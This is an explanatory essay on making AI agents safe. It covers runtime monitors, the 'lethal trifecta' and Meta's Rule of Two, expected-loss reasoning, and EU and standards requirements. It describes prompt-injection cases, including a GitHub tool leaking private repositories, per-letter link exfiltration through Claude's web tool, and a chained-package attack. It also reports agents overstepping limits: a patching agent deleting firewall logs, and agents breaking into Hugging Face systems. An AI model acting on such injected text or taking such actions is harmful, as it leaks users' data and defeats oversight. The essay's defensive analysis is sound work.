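Simplex is a design for keeping a machine safe while an unverified component controls it. A capable learned controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks that the machine stays within a region known to be safe. When the machine is about to leave that region, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. This is a form of runtime assurance, which enforces safety during operation instead of establishing all of it beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses Simplex as the base of its proposal for vehicles, drones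 and robots that use AI.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If switching controllers takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres first. The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is still at least 50 metres away, whatever the learned controller outputs.

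Engineers can replace the learned controller without redoing this argument, because the argument never relied on the controller. Other changes can invalidate it. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 80 metres to stop plus the same 10 metres for switching, so a monitor that still uses 50 metres will act too late. Someone has to monitor the assumption about the brakes, as with the assumptions behind any other claim.

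Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down above one radiation level and stops above a higher one. Stopping is a reasonable fallback there because people can retrieve the robot later.

### When nobody can undo the harm

Stopping the documentation agent protects the drafts, since a maintainer can discard any bad edits, but it can't retrieve a password the agent has already sent to a stranger. To prevent a disclosure, the monitor has to check every message before it leaves, and the fallback is to send nothing. Ratasich and colleagues use the term "fail-silent" for components that detect their own errors and suppress the wrong output. For disclosure, Simplex therefore amounts to a reference monitor that refuses by default, though such a monitor may still miss a password spelled out in words.

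Designers can sometimes make a harm reversible. A stolen credential that expires after ten minutes is much less useful to an attacker than a permanent one. If a copy of the project's history is stored where the agent cannot reach it, maintainers can restore what the agent deletes, and a day's delay before publication gives them time to withdraw a page. These measures cannot undo the disclosure of personal data or the name of an unannounced product, because nobody can make readers forget what they have read. It is safest to keep such information away from any agent that can send messages.

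Similarly, Dykstra argues that a human supervisor who receives the evidence only after an irreversible action can't prevent the harm. He wants people to decide in advance which actions need review first and which an agent may take alone because they are temporary, minor or easy to reverse.

Doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent that defends a network stops whenever it is unsure, an intruder can carry on. Dykstra would let such an agent temporarily contain a suspected attack but require an operator to confirm any lasting change. This is a useful fallback, although even a temporary block can cut off legitimate users.

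### Use outside prototypes

Researchers have tried change detection on real services. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking one endpoint every hour costs about 14 cents a year. Their method needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large gateway provided them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without token probabilities and reports using it on 131 endpoints. Methods for checking the behaviour of tools are less mature. In an experiment where an agent's tools were swapped for imitations, the method from *ProbeID* reduced the number of tasks with corrupted inputs from 15 to 9 out of 16.

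Working out what a change means for an assurance case is much further from routine use. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their system that works before deployment, and demonstrated it in an illustrative scenario with the nuclear robot. Their software updates the argument automatically when results from one of their two verification tools change, but engineers have to link the other tool's results by hand. Zheng and colleagues' research agenda lists certification over a system's lifetime among the unsolved problems. Dykstra says the mechanisms for detecting invalid claims and identifying which claims a change affects remain "largely unspecified".

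A developer can use a crude version now. Before each run, a short script compares the AI model's version, the prompts, the permissions and the tool descriptions with the approved ones, and blocks the agent from starting if anything differs. The script would have stopped the documentation agent on Monday morning, but it would not detect a change to the AI model if the supplier kept the same version number.

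## How much assurance is enough for a given use?

A script that checks the documentation agent against its approved configuration helps only if approving that configuration was the right decision. Judging that requires knowing what the developer will use the agent for, what harm a failure could cause and who is entitled to accept the risk.

As an invented example, suppose a project's owner will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a year from attacks. Strangers plant 1,000 hostile issues a year, and tests support an upper limit of 0.1% on their success rate. If the worst outcome is a bad draft that wastes $50 of a maintainer's time, the expected loss is at most $50 a year, and the evidence is more than sufficient. If the first success discloses cloud credentials and costs $200,000, and later ones add no further loss, the expected loss could be as high as about $126,000 a year on the same evidence.

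To bring the expected loss down to $1,000 by strengthening the evidence, the developer would have to show that the chance of a leak is at most 0.5% a year, or about 0.0005% per hostile issue. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes 600,000 tests in which no attack succeeds, and the tests would have to resemble next year's attacks. Alternatively, the developer could restrict the system until the existing evidence is enough. Willison recommends in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. If a stolen credential can cost the project only $1,000, the expected loss falls to about $630 without further tests.

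Strong test results fall well short of what the first option needs. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against coding agents running three recent Claude models with automatic checks, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that supports an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate per attempt. Willison hopes the problem is solved but describes an attack he doubts such checks could stop, in which one package's instructions say to use a second package to download some files before running the tests, and the second package steals the data.

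OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision. Narrowing reduces this effect, whereas testing estimates how often an attack succeeds. The guide also illustrates why entitlement matters with an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew a subscription it needs before it lapses. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal would commit the company to a contract, and nobody has authorised the agent to do that.

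### Safer tasks and fewer powers

The simplest way to narrow a system is to use it only where failure matters little. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. The nightly count of open issues does not need one, because a short script can do it.

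A routine task can still be dangerous if the agent has too much access. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The same request would do much less harm if the agent could write only where patches are installed.

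Designers can also keep an agent's work reversible. OpenAI's guide describes a coding agent that is allowed to open a draft pull request (a proposed change that somebody else must accept) but not to merge it. If the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test, the agent may waste time on a harmful proposal, but the proposal does not reach production.

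Removing tools helps because a tool can bring in hostile text and can give the agent another way to act on that text. The combination of tools matters more than the number, which is why two well-known rules concern combinations.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Together they let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the data. He cites a single GitHub tool that provided all three, since it could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

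Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to attacks that change something without stealing data. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. At a minimum, its actions need approval from a person or another reliable check. Meta supports the rule with an argument about how attacks work rather than with measurements. It argues that an attacker who wants to steal private data needs untrusted input to carry the instruction, access to find the data and a channel to send it out.

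The documentation agent as first described has all three. The developer can remove any one of them, at a different price.

| What the developer removes | How the agent works afterwards | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only text written by maintainers | Learn from strangers that a page is wrong |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It works on a copy of the public files, without credentials | Explain private settings or run tests that need a login |
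| Changes and outside communication | It has no network access, and a maintainer approves each draft | Publish unattended, check links or download packages |

Removing access to private data would probably limit this agent the least, because most of what it needs in a public project is already public. Under Meta's rule, it could then read strangers' issues and publish corrections by itself. But a stranger could then use the agent to put a malicious installation command on a public page.

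Willison came to a similar objection. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised Meta's rule for covering changes of state, which his own rule leaves out. He then said in a comment, posted as simonw (2025), that Meta's rule wrongly marks untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe, and that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta does say that the rule is not sufficient protection, and excludes "lower consequence" results such as misinformation in an agent's response. But misinformation is not a minor result when it is a command that readers will run. The developer should therefore remove private data and also keep the maintainer's approval, which is more than the rule requires.

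Meta lets an agent switch configurations during a session. For example, the agent might research a question on the internet and then permanently give up outside communication before opening internal systems. Dongol's analysis of fences implies that this protects private data only if the agent has none in its context or memory when it starts.

It is also hard to be sure that an agent has no way to communicate. Anthropic let Claude's web tool visit only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how a researcher, Ayush Paul, got around this with a website that had a separate link for each letter. Claude followed instructions on the site to find the user's profile by opening the links that spelled the user's name, so the sequence of page visits revealed the name to the site's owner. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from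 following links on pages it has fetched.

Vendors have begun to offer modes that restrict what a system can do. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts the network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data, using fixed rules that do not depend on an AI model's judgement. It does not stop injected text from making an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief said that the mode removes some functionality and "is not meant for everyone".

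Some useful agents fit neither rule. Meta mentions background processes, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. A debugging agent that reads private data, uses packages from the internet and can change files also has all three properties, and removing any one of them may prevent it from finishing.

### What official texts require

Official texts differ in whether they require a design property, a process or a level of risk. The joint guidance covers all three. It recommends design properties such as minimal privileges, a separate identity for each agent and short-lived credentials, and processes such as threat modelling, red-teaming and a gradual increase in autonomy. It also confines agents to low-risk tasks, but sets no threshold for low risk. A developer could use permission lists, test reports, logs and the name of the risk owner to show compliance, but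 would also need to argue that the task is low-risk.

It largely follows established engineering practice and adds continuous monitoring. It places AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks, much as CISA, one of its co-authors, did earlier. It also says that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible", which explains why it recommends narrowing how agents are used rather than waiting for better tests.

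In the guidance's appendix, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises using only components that the owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance because, taken literally, it rules out every large language model, and so every agent the guidance describes. The advice is workable if it means that the owner must understand what a component can access and change, which is possible for an untrusted AI model behind a monitor.

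The guidance also refers readers to the UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI and to the standard that the European standards body ETSI based on it. According to its title, the ETSI standard sets "baseline" requirements for AI models and systems, meaning a minimum for systems in general. A developer could show compliance by checking the agent against each requirement, but would still have to decide whether the minimum is enough for an agent that can reach the cloud credentials.

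Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It does not prescribe a method. Providers must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use, but the article requires no equivalent figure for cybersecurity. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, which fits the view that some attacks will succeed and defence must continue.

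*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates the evidence for compliance into two kinds. Some items have a yes-or-no answer and are easy to audit, such as whether the provider has penetration tests and vulnerability scans on file. Others take judgement, such as whether the protections are strong and appropriate, and these determine whether the system meets Article 15.

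The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in its Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The documentation agent would probably fall outside both groups.

Lawmakers postponed these dates partly because the supporting standards were late. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially published for this purpose) is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared.

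The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is still a draft. It mostly sets out a process in which the provider identifies what needs protecting, the vulnerabilities, the threats and the risks, then chooses measures, tests them and documents each step. It also has sections on accepting risks, when to repeat tests during a system's life, and acceptance criteria for the results. DIN, the German standards body, says in its summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that the draft offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given goal. If the criteria work, they would turn some of FOKUS's judgements into checks.

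In the US, NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. OpenAI's guide cites an AI Agent Standards Initiative and an analysis of responses to a request for information about agent security. Neither sets requirements for developers. NIST's advice to abandon "one and done" security suggests the agency favours a continuing process.

### Rules about process and rules about technology

A company can follow a process without becoming secure. The documentation agent's developer could hire a red team for one day, file its report and answer yes to FOKUS's question about tests. But a failed one-day attack is only weak evidence that the credentials are safe, as in the earlier calculation. A process rule can also reward documents over results, which Bloomfield sees as a danger in assurance generally.

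Technical requirements are easier to check and harder to satisfy with a mere show of effort. An engineer can find out within minutes whether the agent can open the credentials file. But rules that name a technique can become outdated. A law from 2024 might reasonably have required a person to approve every risky command. By 2026, Anthropic's study had found an automated check far better at this than people, but companies would have had to keep relying on human approval until the law changed.

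The European texts show how slowly written lists of threats adapt. Article 15 names poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs that cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the AI model. It does not name prompt injection, although that can count as an input that causes a mistake. The draft standard has about eleven pages on measures against the named categories and about one on other threats related to generative AI.

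Writing standards faster could leave known faults in the first version. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they can skip the final formal vote on urgent AI standards if the public consultation goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version. Providers who follow the first version may count as compliant despite those faults.

Rules about access probably last longer than rules about techniques. The rule "An agent that reads text from strangers must not hold permanent credentials" would still make sense if attackers changed their wording or the agent ran a different AI model. But Meta says its own combination rule should apply only until AI models can reliably refuse injections. Lawmakers could fix a few such limits and leave the choice of tests to a process. They would still have to decide which uses need an exception, and a debugging agent would be an early candidate.

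### When the loss falls on somebody else

So far, the project's owner has been accepting their own losses. But if the agent publishes a harmful installation command, most of the harm falls on the people who run the command, who were never asked to accept that risk.

Suppose that dropping the maintainer's review saves the project $2,000 a year and creates a 10% yearly chance that a harmful command goes out. If 100 readers run it and each loses $500, their combined expected loss is $5,000 a year. The project loses only the time it takes to correct the page. An owner who counts only the project's costs will drop the review, although the project and its readers together would be better off keeping it.

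Such losses are not confined to small projects. Hugging Face had no part in the test from which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

OpenAI's guide says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, and the joint guidance calls for policies that define legal accountability and ownership of risk. Both help identify who must answer for a failure, but neither gives the risk owner the right to accept losses on behalf of strangers or ensures that anyone compensates them. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) similarly criticises a NIST playbook for leaving victims exposed.

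Legal liability would make the owner consider the readers' losses, but only if the readers can trace the damage to the page and the project can pay. A volunteer project may have no money, and a reader whose files disappear may never suspect the installation instructions. A provision like Article 15 sets a required level in advance, and an owner cannot waive it by signing a risk register. However, it covers only the uses that lawmakers have classified as high-risk.

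The project could instead tell readers which pages no person has reviewed. Some would then avoid those pages or run the commands in a disposable virtual machine. Others would miss the warning or not know how to judge the risk, so the warning is weak evidence that they accepted that risk. Keeping the review protects them better, and the project, which chose to use the agent, pays the $2,000.
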